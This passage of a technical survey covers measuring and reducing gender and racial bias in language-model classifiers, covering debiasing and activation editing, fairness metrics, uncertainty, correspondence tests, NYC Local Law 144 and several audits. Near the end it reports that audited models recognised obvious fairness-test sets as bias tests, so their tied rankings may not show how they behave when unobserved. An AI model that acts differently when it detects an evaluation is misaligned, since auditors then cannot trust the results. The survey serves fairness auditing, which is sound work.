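Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models to predict employment in census data from Utah, high income in the Adult dataset and credit risk in German Credit, which covers 1,000 people. They rewrote each person's record, including sex, as text. In one setting, they froze the language model and trained a logistic regression on its embeddings. In the other, they fine-tuned it as a classifier. The table shows the gaps between men and women before and after debiasing, averaged over three divisions of the data.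 "Odds" is the TPR gap plus the gap in false positive rates.

| Model and setting | Employment, parity | Employment, odds | Adult, parity | Adult, odds | German Credit, parity | German Credit, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, frozen | 0.084 → 0.071 | 0.268 → 0.258 | 0.302 → 0.299 | 0.312 → 0.291 | 0.079 → 0.073 | 0.171 → 0.152 |
| Gemma, frozen | 0.071 → 0.054 | 0.264 → 0.248 | 0.303 → 0.301 | 0.291 → 0.288 | 0.063 → 0.067 | 0.094 → 0.141 |
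| Phi, frozen | 0.075 → 0.063 | 0.287 → 0.261 | 0.303 → 0.302 | 0.292 → 0.287 | 0.038 → 0.024 | 0.097 → 0.082 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.050 → 0.118 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi, fine-tuned | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.138 → 0.070 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

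Most of the gaps shrank, but usually by very little. The debiasing method had removed at least 85% of the gap between the models' answers, but on the two larger datasets the parity gap fell by an average of only 0.8 percentage points with frozen embeddings and 0.7 points with fine-tuning. The best results on these datasets were for equalized odds on Adult, where the fine-tuned models' gaps fell by 7 to 11%. A perfect classifier on Adult would have a parity gap of about 0.20, because the base rates differ by that much. All the language models had parity gaps near or above 0.30 before and after debiasing.

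For the fine-tuned models, the improvements in parity and equalized odds are statistically significant by a sign test (p = 0.019 for each). Eight of the nine gaps shrank on each measure. If each gap were equally likely to shrink or grow, eight or more would shrink 10 times in 512. The test doesn't account for the size of the changes, so Llama's reduction of 0.005 on Adult counts as much as Phi's reduction of 0.068 on German Credit. The nine results are also not independent, since they come from only three datasets.

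German Credit is too small to show reliably whether the parity gap changed. In a test set of 200 people, about 60 of them women, the gap would have a standard error of around 0.07. Llama's gap rose by 0.068 and Phi's fell by the same amount, so chance could explain both. The fine-tuned models were also right only 64% to 68% of the time, while calling everyone a good credit risk would be right 70% of the time.

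Arzaghi and colleagues found that debiasing worked better when they also added a copy of every training record with the gender flipped. For frozen Llama embeddings on the employment task, the parity gap was 0.071 with debiasing alone, 0.080 with the flipped copies alone and 0.014 with both. The same pattern held for frozen embeddings from the other two models, but not for fine-tuned models. On the Adult dataset, the gap stayed close to 0.29 or above even with both methods.

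### Editing a model while it decides

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the strongest positive result. Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview job applicants, without training the models on hiring data. They took résumés from an information technology dataset and varied only the names and pronouns, to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

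With short prompts, the models showed almost no bias. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The race gap rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias persisted after Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from the company description.

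They then edited the activations, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers, in four open models. Their method, affine concept editing, has these steps:

1. Run the model on a separate set of invented decision scenarios and average its activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
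3. Find b, the midpoint between the two group averages along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation v with v − (v · u − b)u, so that its component along u is always b.

If the group averages along u are 3 and 1, for example, b is 2, and a word's component of 3.4 becomes 2. The model also subtracts the corresponding term for the gender direction. A common alternative is to add a vector that pushes activations away from the sensitive direction, but this requires choosing a strength, whereas setting the component to a midpoint does not. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) chooses the strength by measuring bias and accuracy over a range of values.

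The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It also worked for a signal that was absent from the scenarios used to find the directions. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this preference.

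The edit succeeded without completely erasing race from the activations. The division in step 2 generally makes u differ from the direction between the group means, so the edit, unlike LEACE, does not make those means equal. A linear probe might still detect race in the edited activations.

The edit has side effects that vary by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral and 3.7 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. That Gemma model also recommended more candidates, 67.0% instead of 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but some of this 13.5-point increase must have another cause. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would have increased the average by only about 12 points, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

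The experiment covered two racial groups, two genders and one occupational field, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. The edit requires access to a model's activations, which most customers of closed models don't have.

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the edit by late 2026, but later studies have examined the bias it is meant to correct. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Japanese résumés. All five favoured women, and telling them to be neutral about gender made no meaningful difference. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models and found that those favouring Black-sounding names also tended to favour female names, but that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used résumés from Karvonen and Marks's dataset and found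 no significant group differences in hiring rates, so the original bias does not appear in every model and prompt.

*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested a similar method on language models that make recommendations, removing from their internal representations the direction that separates prompts about women from prompts about men. The internal bias score fell in all three conditions, but the paper concludes that the edit may redistribute the outputs' sensitivity to gender without removing it.

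### What separates success from failure

Training a model after the edit can undo it. Karvonen and Marks apply their edit during every decision, whereas fine-tuning in the experiments of Steed and colleagues could change every weight after debiasing. The results with fixed word vectors and with frozen embeddings on Adult show that freezing the model is not enough if someone still trains a classifier on top. The new classification layer can learn to use whatever group information is left.

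Where the edit is made probably matters too. Sent-debias changed RoBERTa's word embeddings, so all the later layers could still recover gender from the rest of the text. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, so the model could not rebuild the same signal along the same direction in later layers. *Fair on the Surface?* edited only selected layers. These experiments also differ in their models and tasks, so the number of layers edited may not explain their different results.

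Task data is a separate source of bias that editing the model cannot remove. Karvonen and Marks used no past hiring decisions, so the bias they measured came from the model and the prompt. The toxicity experiment and the combined method on the employment data suggest that a developer who trains on labelled decisions has to address bias from both the model and the task data.

The choice of fairness criterion may matter most. Karvonen and Marks measured whether a model treats the same résumé differently when the name changes. Deleting names and pronouns would also eliminate that difference, so their edit is most useful for signals such as colleges, which an employer may not want to delete. Reducing the difference does not necessarily reduce the TPR gap. In Tokpo and colleagues' experiments, Sent-debias made a classifier much less sensitive to swapped gender words but barely changed its TPR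 gap. Karvonen and Marks had no record of which applicants were qualified, so their edit's effect on each group's TPR is unknown.

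## Measuring group disparities in a classifier

No property of the representation guarantees a fair classifier, so a developer has to measure the classifier's own decisions. This involves a series of choices, and several of them can reverse the verdict. It is best to make them before seeing any results, in this order:

1. Define the decision and the harm that an error would do.
2. Choose the fairness criterion that captures this harm.
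3. Draw a test set from the people the classifier will judge.
4. Find out which group each person belongs to.
5. Compute the gap for every class and subgroup, and only then combine the gaps.
6. State how uncertain the gaps are.
7. Compare the debiased classifier with the original one at equal accuracy.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, suggest that the developer of a CV-screening system might tolerate a gap in false positive rates more readily than a gap in true positive rates. The priorities are reversed for a filter that removes toxic comments, because a false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong. They reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that a third reported only intrinsic bias. The others typically used three or fewer measures of the classifier's behaviour and did not explain the choice.

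### The test set

Orgad and Belinkov trained a RoBERTa classifier on Bias in Bios and tested it on the original test data and on two versions with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They made one version by repeating biographies of the less common gender in each occupation and the other by discarding biographies of the more common gender.

| Measure | Original | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by discarding |
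|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of TPR gap with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of precision gap with share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Summary score for violations of equalized odds | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

An invented example shows why the precision result changes sign. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and mislabels 2% of non-nurse women and 1% of non-nurse men as nurses. If 90 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men are nurses, its precision is 82% for women and 45% for men, mostly because male nurses are rare. With 50 nurses per 1,000 people in each group, the same classifier's precision is 70% for women and 81% for men. Its true positive rates don't change, because they depend only on how it classifies actual nurses.

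The large drop in the last row is odder, because repeating or discarding biographies at random doesn't change, on average, the mix of predictions for each gender within an occupation. The drop must therefore come mainly from how the score combines those predictions.

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets because the data used to measure a model's bias should itself be as unbiased as possible. Balanced sets suit comparisons between models, but a recruiter who wants to know how many people on a shortlist are really nurses needs the precision among actual applicants. Results for the population the classifier will be used on should therefore come first.

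An unrepresentative test set can reverse the sign of a measured gap. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 auditors who each used a share of a set of online comments to test the language model Qwen2.5 as a toxicity filter. When the shares were alike, the middle 90% of the auditors' estimates of the gap in flagging rates spanned 0.14. When the shares were very different, the estimates spanned 1.81 out of a possible 2, and many had the wrong sign. The simulation divided the comments partly by how the model had classified them, which probably made the shares differ more than most real auditors' samples would. The remedy is to add up all the auditors' counts and compute one gap from the totals, because averaging their separate gaps would give a small, unrepresentative sample as much weight as a large one.

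### Missing group labels

Few text datasets record anyone's gender or race. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, proposes labelling a random sample by hand and reporting a confidence interval for the gap between groups. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, paid crowd workers to label which identities 450,000 online comments referred to. The researchers chose some of the comments using a model that predicted which ones mentioned an identity, so the sample was not fully random. The labels also record whom a comment is about, not who wrote it, so they can't show whether a filter treats comments written by members of one group worse than those written by others.

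A cheaper option is to infer each person's group with software. Suppose there are equally many qualified men and women, and the software mislabels 10% of each at random. A true gap of 10 points will then appear to be 8 points. But the software's mistakes are rarely random. Software that infers gender from biographies will mislabel women whose biographies resemble men's, and if the occupation classifier favours biographies that resemble men's, the measured gap can exceed the true one.

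Sometimes only aggregate statistics are available, and *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) derives bounds on a classifier's unfairness from them. A simple version follows from the earlier formula, in which acceptance rates under equalized odds differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. Since TPR − FPR can't exceed 1, acceptance rates can't differ by more than base rates do. Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another are qualified, and a classifier accepts 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. These totals are enough to show that it violates equalized odds, because acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points and base rates by only 10.

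### Differences, ratios and averages

True positive rates of 90% and 80% differ by 10 points, and so do rates of 20% and 10%. The ratios are 0.89 and 0.50, so the second gap looks much larger as a ratio. However, a ratio, unlike a difference, also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the difference is 8 points for both approvals and rejections. The ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which looks like a small disparity, yet the second group is five times as likely to be rejected.

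With several groups and classes, the developer also has to decide how to combine the gaps. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists nine published ways to combine groups within a class and three ways to combine classes. Suppose one classifier has a gap of 5 points in each of four occupations, and another has no gap in three of them and a gap of 16 points in the fourth. The second classifier has the smaller average gap, 4 points compared with 5, but the larger maximum gap, so which one ranks as fairer depends on how the developer combines the classes.

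| Summary | Even gaps | One large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 4 |
| Root mean square | 5 | 8 |
| Largest | 5 | 16 |

The second classifier does better on the average, and the first does better on the other two summaries. A developer who cares most about the worst-treated people should report the largest gap.

Averages over broad groups can also hide differences within them. Han and colleagues divided the people in Bias in Bios by gender and by whether their home country was wealthy, then compared two versions of one classifier, saved after five and nine passes over the training data. For DJs, the later version performed fairly evenly across wealthy and other countries, but not across men and women. The earlier version was uneven on both, but seemed to recognise more DJs overall. But subgroups quickly become tiny. Of the 221 rappers in the training data, only about two were women from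 outside the wealthy countries.

Han and colleagues suggest publishing, for each group, a table that counts every combination of true and predicted class. With 28 occupations and four groups, the tables contain 3,136 numbers, and readers can use them to compute most of the measures they might prefer.

### One threshold or all of them

Many classifiers produce a score, and the user picks the threshold. Suppose a toxicity filter gives harmless comments a score of 0.1, or 0.4 if they mention a certain group, and gives all toxic comments 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter makes no errors. At 0.3, it flags every harmless comment that mentions the group.

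Borkan and colleagues therefore propose measures that don't depend on a threshold. Three of them use AUROC to measure how reliably toxic comments outscore harmless ones:

- Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group.
- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value warns of false positives.
- BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value warns of false negatives.

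The other two, called average equality gaps, compare comments with the same label. For harmless comments, the gap is the probability that a comment that mentions the group scores higher than one that doesn't, minus 0.5. In the invented example, this gap is 0.5, its maximum, even though all three AUCs are a perfect 1.

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of a public toxicity classifier, the later one with bias mitigation. On simple test sentences containing the word "gay", BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84, so the later version confused far fewer harmless sentences with toxic ones. But the gap for harmless sentences fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, meaning that a harmless sentence with "gay" still got a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence about someone else roughly 97% of the time. The mitigation therefore helped a site that removes comments above a high threshold,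 but hardly helped one that ranks harmless comments by score.

AUC-based measures can fail if one mixes the groups carelessly. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) found that pinned AUC, an earlier measure, was ineffective when the share of toxic comments differed between groups. Such differences are common. In Borkan and colleagues' data, 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. If the classifier will only ever run at one threshold, threshold-free measures are unnecessary, because the gap at that threshold is the one that affects people.

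### The uncertainty of a gap

Suppose a classifier finds 70% of 100 qualified women and 80% of 400 qualified men. The gap is 0.10, and its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = √(0.0021 + 0.0004) = 0.05.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.002 to 0.198, so the true gap could be almost zero or almost 20 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample of women. Testing another 100 women would reduce the standard error to 0.038, while testing another 400 men would reduce it only to 0.048.

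A small test can't prove fairness either. If the classifier had found 80% of each group, the interval would still extend almost 9 points in each direction. A developer who tests 28 occupations separately should also expect one or two significant gaps by chance, even if the classifier has no real gaps.

Ethayarajh calculated how many examples it takes to show a gap of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a system that is more accurate on sentences with stereotypical gender roles, it takes 11,903 examples, 3.8 times the size of WinoBias. Ethayarajh concluded that such datasets are too small to identify bias except in the most egregious cases.

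This calculation is too pessimistic because it uses a bound that holds for any distribution and assumes the largest possible variance, which would require the system to get every sentence wrong. Under the usual formula, a measured gap of 5 points between accuracies of 80% and 75% is significant with about 1,070 sentences. A developer would need about 2,200 to detect a true gap of that size four times out of five, and WinoBias has 3,160. In Ethayarajh's experiments, the 95% intervals contained the true value every time, which also suggests that they are wider than necessary.

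### Why summary scores are too high

Scores that summarize disparity across many groups tend to overstate it. Suppose a classifier is exactly 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, and the test set has 50 people from each. The measured accuracies will still have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the best and worst groups will typically be more than 25 points apart.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this affects every summary they examined, including the largest gap and the average gap. For the variance between groups they give the exact size of the error:

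expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' results.

One can estimate the last term and subtract it. Confidence intervals need a larger correction because the usual method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the test data and recomputes the score each time, which adds sampling noise a second time. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap result. In simulations with no true differences between groups, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero with no correction or the single correction, but contained it more than 99% of the time with the double correction.

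The correction can change whether a disparity appears statistically significant. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult income data and compared its true positive rate across five racial groups and eight age groups. The rates appeared to vary significantly by both race and age before the correction, but afterward both intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

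Sampling error inflates the average absolute TPR gap on Bias in Bios in the same way. An occupation with no true gap and a standard error of 0.05 will have an estimated absolute gap of 0.04 on average.

### Comparing classifiers at equal accuracy

Debiasing methods usually have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so the results depend on which version of each method a researcher picks. Han and colleagues compared INLP with three kinds of adversarial removal (ADV, DADV and A-ADV) on Bias in Bios. They picked a version of each method by several rules, then ranked the chosen versions by their distance from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness, which is a score of 100 and means there are no TPR gaps. Each method ranked first under at least one rule.

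| Rule for picking a version | Winner | Accuracy | Fairness | Fairness of the original, diluted to the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | INLP | 81.4% | 62 | 58 |
| Fairest within 10 points of the original accuracy | ADV | 79.1% | 65 | 60 |
| Closest to perfect on both | A-ADV | 69.7% | 79 | 68 |
| Fairest | DADV | 61.8% | 89 | 74 |

Choosing the fairest version of a model regardless of accuracy can give absurd results. For INLP, this rule led to a model with a perfect fairness score and an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up 29.9% of the training data, so the model almost certainly predicted "professor" for everyone.

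Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against fairness, which avoids having to pick one version of each method. This helps researchers, but a developer deploys only one version, so most of the curve may be irrelevant to them. They can instead set a minimum accuracy in advance and choose the fairest version that reaches it.

The last column of the table is a simple check on whether a method does more than make the classifier worse. It compares each method with a baseline, which is the original classifier (about 82% accuracy and a fairness score of 58) with a random share q of its predictions replaced by "professor". The replacement multiplies every TPR gap by 1 − q and lowers accuracy. Nobody would deploy this baseline, but a debiasing method should beat it, and all four winners do.

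Some of the nonlinear erasure methods discussed earlier do not reduce the TPR gap more than dilution would. KRaM's gap was 0.065, but diluting the original classifier to KRaM's accuracy of 51.4% would give a gap of about 0.061. LEOPARD with 250 dimensions had a gap of 0.106, which is smaller than the gap of about 0.124 that dilution to LEOPARD's accuracy would give.

### Wrong test labels

All measures based on true positives assume that the labels are correct. Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 50 who are qualified. The recorded labels are positive for all 50 in group a but for only 30 of the 50 in group b. A classifier that reproduces these labels exactly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it accepts all the qualified people in group a and only 60% of those in group b.

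A classifier that accepted exactly the qualified people would fail the same test. It would accept 20 of the 70 people labeled unqualified in group b, a false positive rate of 29%, and none of those labeled unqualified in group a. A larger test set doesn't help, because the error is in the labels, not the sampling.

Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on accurate labels. They partly addressed this by collecting many ratings per comment and by adding 77,000 template-based sentences that are clearly toxic or clearly harmless whichever group they mention. In hiring or lending, a developer can ask several experts to relabel a random sample of cases with the group signals hidden, or use a later outcome such as job performance. But outcomes can be biased too, and they usually exist only for people who were accepted.

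### Two audits from 2026

In October 2026, Biswas and colleagues audited the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Bias in Bios. They gave the model each biography and a list of 25 occupations, without training it for the task. They tested for demographic parity among people in the same sector and called the model unfair if the gap exceeded 5 points. The audit is brief because the paper is mainly about dishonest auditors. The last two columns of the table are estimates of the true shares, based on counts that Han and colleagues published for part of the dataset.

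| Sector and prediction | Men, predicted | Women, predicted | Men, actual | Women, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, nurse | 2.8% | 30.0% | about 4% | about 35% |
| Healthcare, physician | 57.1% | 42.3% | about 46% | about 41% |
| Education, teacher | 3.5% | 9.8% | about 9% | about 15% |

Biswas and colleagues class the first case as "very unfair", the second as "moderate" and the third as "near-fair". Base rates change this ranking. Among healthcare workers in the data, the share who are nurses is about 31 points higher for women than for men, so even a perfect classifier would have a larger gap than Llama's 27 points. The physician result is more troubling. The true shares differ by only about 5 points but Llama's predicted shares differ by 15, which violates equalized odds. The teacher predictions violate it too. Llama labels so few men as teachers that it can have correctly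 identified at most about 38% of the male teachers, and with a true positive rate that low, equalized odds would allow a gap of only about 2 points.

Biswas and colleagues chose demographic parity because an auditor can compute it from a model's outputs alone. That is a good reason when true labels are missing, but the Bias in Bios dataset includes true labels.

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) measures disparity as the absolute difference between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate, for groups defined by race and gender. The April 2026 audit covered 471 clients of a nonprofit that works with homeless people. The models predicted the best housing each client would reach by 2021, on four levels from the street to permanent supportive housing. Some versions also received summaries of outreach workers'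 casenotes.

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no text | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| The same with casenote summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| The same with summaries and the most predictive feature highlighted | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |

The first two models are equally fair by the average gap, but the random forest is fairer by the largest gap. Lee and colleagues conclude that combining fine-tuning with summaries can improve both accuracy and fairness.

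The test set is too small to support this. It held 15% of the clients, about 71 people, and the data had roughly four men for every woman. That leaves about 14 women across four housing levels. If a level has four women, changing one prediction moves their true positive rate by 25 points, more than the difference between the second and third rows. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

The labels are also a doubtful standard of fairness. Lee and colleagues note the long history of racial discrimination by landlords. A model that accurately predicts who found housing will partly predict whom landlords accepted. An organisation that used it to decide whom to help could satisfy equal opportunity and still repeat the discrimination.

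### The impact ratio in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 makes one measure of group disparity compulsory. As Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, summarizes it, an employer that screens people for jobs in the city with an automated tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates in advance. The city's rules require auditors to report an impact ratio:

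impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors compute the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, but many employers compare theirs with 0.8, a rule of thumb from US employment law.

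The impact ratio expresses demographic parity as a ratio, so it ignores qualifications. In the example that introduced the fairness criteria, a flawless classifier would accept 50% of group a and 20% of group b, an impact ratio of 0.40. The classifier adjusted to satisfy equalized odds has a ratio of 0.53. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove that the tool makes more errors about one group. The ratio's advantage is that it can be computed without true labels, so biased labels can't hide a disparity in acceptance rates.

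The city has enforced the law since July 2023, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe it as still in effect in August 2026. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations.

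## Testing a classifier with inputs that differ only in group signals

A classifier's true positive rates may differ between two groups because it responds to group signals such as "she", or because the groups' texts differ in other ways that affect the decision, such as how often surgeons' biographies mention operations. The gap alone doesn't distinguish these causes, so to isolate the response to group signals, a developer can write inputs that are identical except for those signals and compare the outputs. Every version should get the same decision, so the test works even when nobody knows which decision is correct.

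### Identity-term templates

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as toxic.

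To measure the problem, they wrote sentences with a slot for an identity term. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever term fills the slot, and "I hate all ___" is always toxic. Filling the slots with many terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves.

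Their summary score, which Jin and colleagues later used for hate speech, is the sum of the distances between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. If the overall rate is 10% and three terms have rates of 5%, 5% and 20%, the score is 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 points. The score grows with the number of terms, so two classifiers' scores are comparable only on the same list of terms. Template sentences are also much shorter and plainer than most real comments, so they give a classifier less context.

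### Paired challenge sentences

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, the coreference test used in several of the experiments on embeddings. Its sentences pair occupations from a list of 40. A sentence of this kind is "The carpenter phoned the receptionist because she needed the customer's address." The context indicates that the pronoun refers to the carpenter, whether it is "she" or "he". In the employment statistics used for the test, women were 2% of carpenters and 90% of receptionists, so a biased system will tend to choose the carpenter for "he" and the receptionist for "she".

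In other items, grammar alone determines the answer, as in "The carpenter phoned the receptionist and then thanked him for the address." A system passes if, for both kinds of item, it is equally accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The table gives F1 scores for the best coreference system of the time. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Version | Context items, fit | Context items, contradict | Grammar items, fit | Grammar items, contradict |
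|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |
| Names in training text replaced by placeholders | 73.5 | 51.2 | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| Hard-debiased word embeddings | 67.2 | 59.3 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Gender-swapped copies of the training text | 63.9 | 62.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 |

The third row shows one of the clearest successes for debiased embeddings. They cut the gap on context items from 22 to 8 points, which fits Katô and Miyao's finding that this task depends closely on how an embedding associates occupations with gender. The system still needed changes to its training text to pass.

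Challenge sentences exaggerate how much a bias matters in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues also tested the system from the second row on ordinary text with the genders swapped. Its score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, because ordinary text usually contains other clues. WinoBias can therefore show that a system has a gender bias, but not how often the bias changes a result. Zhao and colleagues also warn that passing the test doesn't prove a system unbiased.

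### Correspondence tests

A correspondence test applies the same idea to whole documents. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and, as Gao and colleagues recount, those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. To test a classifier in this way, a developer can proceed as follows:

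1. Choose base documents like those the classifier will judge.
2. Give each document several names from every group, so that no group gets stronger documents than another.
3. Submit all versions with the same settings, and submit some of them twice without changes.
4. Count the pairs in which the decision changes, separately for each direction.

A test needs several names because each name has its own associations. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports toxicity scores for four sentences that differ only in the celebrity named. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90, and the same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry, 0.74 with Taylor Swift and 0.69 with Rihanna. Comparing one man with one woman could not separate the effect of gender from the effect of those two people's reputations.

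The repeated submissions show how often the decision changes even when the input stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a clinical AI agent that changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of repeated submissions. If swapping names changes 8% of that agent's decisions, the swaps may have had no effect.

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded Black or White. The model accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The acceptance rates therefore differed by (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.16. With unrelated applicants in the two groups and acceptance rates near 50%, the standard error would have been about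 0.46, so pairing makes the test roughly three times as precise. For a classifier that outputs a score, the corresponding measure is the average score difference, which Isley and colleagues used in their admissions study.

### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

Correspondence tests of language models give conflicting results even about which groups the models favour. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, attributes much of this conflict to question format. Fourteen models judging requests for financial aid favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some groups when they ranked requests side by side.

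Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 synthetic files in each field and gave each file 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it and ranked files in sets of four. The audit took 40,726 requests.

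They planned 36 comparisons across three fields and three formats. These compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.2).

Some sets of four contained the same file under four names, one from each racial group. The models tied all four every time. But the instructions allowed ties, and the models also tied every set of files that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models' answers described 89% of the sets with different races, and the same share of those with different hobbies, as tests of fairness or bias. The ties therefore don't show how the models would treat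 the groups when the files differ and the test is less obvious.

Other sets disguised the test by mixing files of different quality, with each race equally common at every quality level and position. The models identified these sets as fairness tests without prompting only 2% of the time. When given a list of possible purposes, they chose fairness testing for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of similar sets with no racial contrast, so including that option in the list probably led them to choose it.

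In the disguised sets, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest group effect, though the difference could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the White-sounding name first could create a racial disparity through list order alone.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar error in their own work. With one rewording of the instructions, files with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than files with White names. But the schedule for that part of the audit had assigned Black names to weaker files. Under the original wording, those files averaged 2.96 points, while the files with White names averaged 3.39. When they compared wordings on the same files, the apparent effect shrank to 0.01 points.

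### Showing that a null result is informative

A test that is too small or too noisy will find no significant disparity even when one exists. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
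| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
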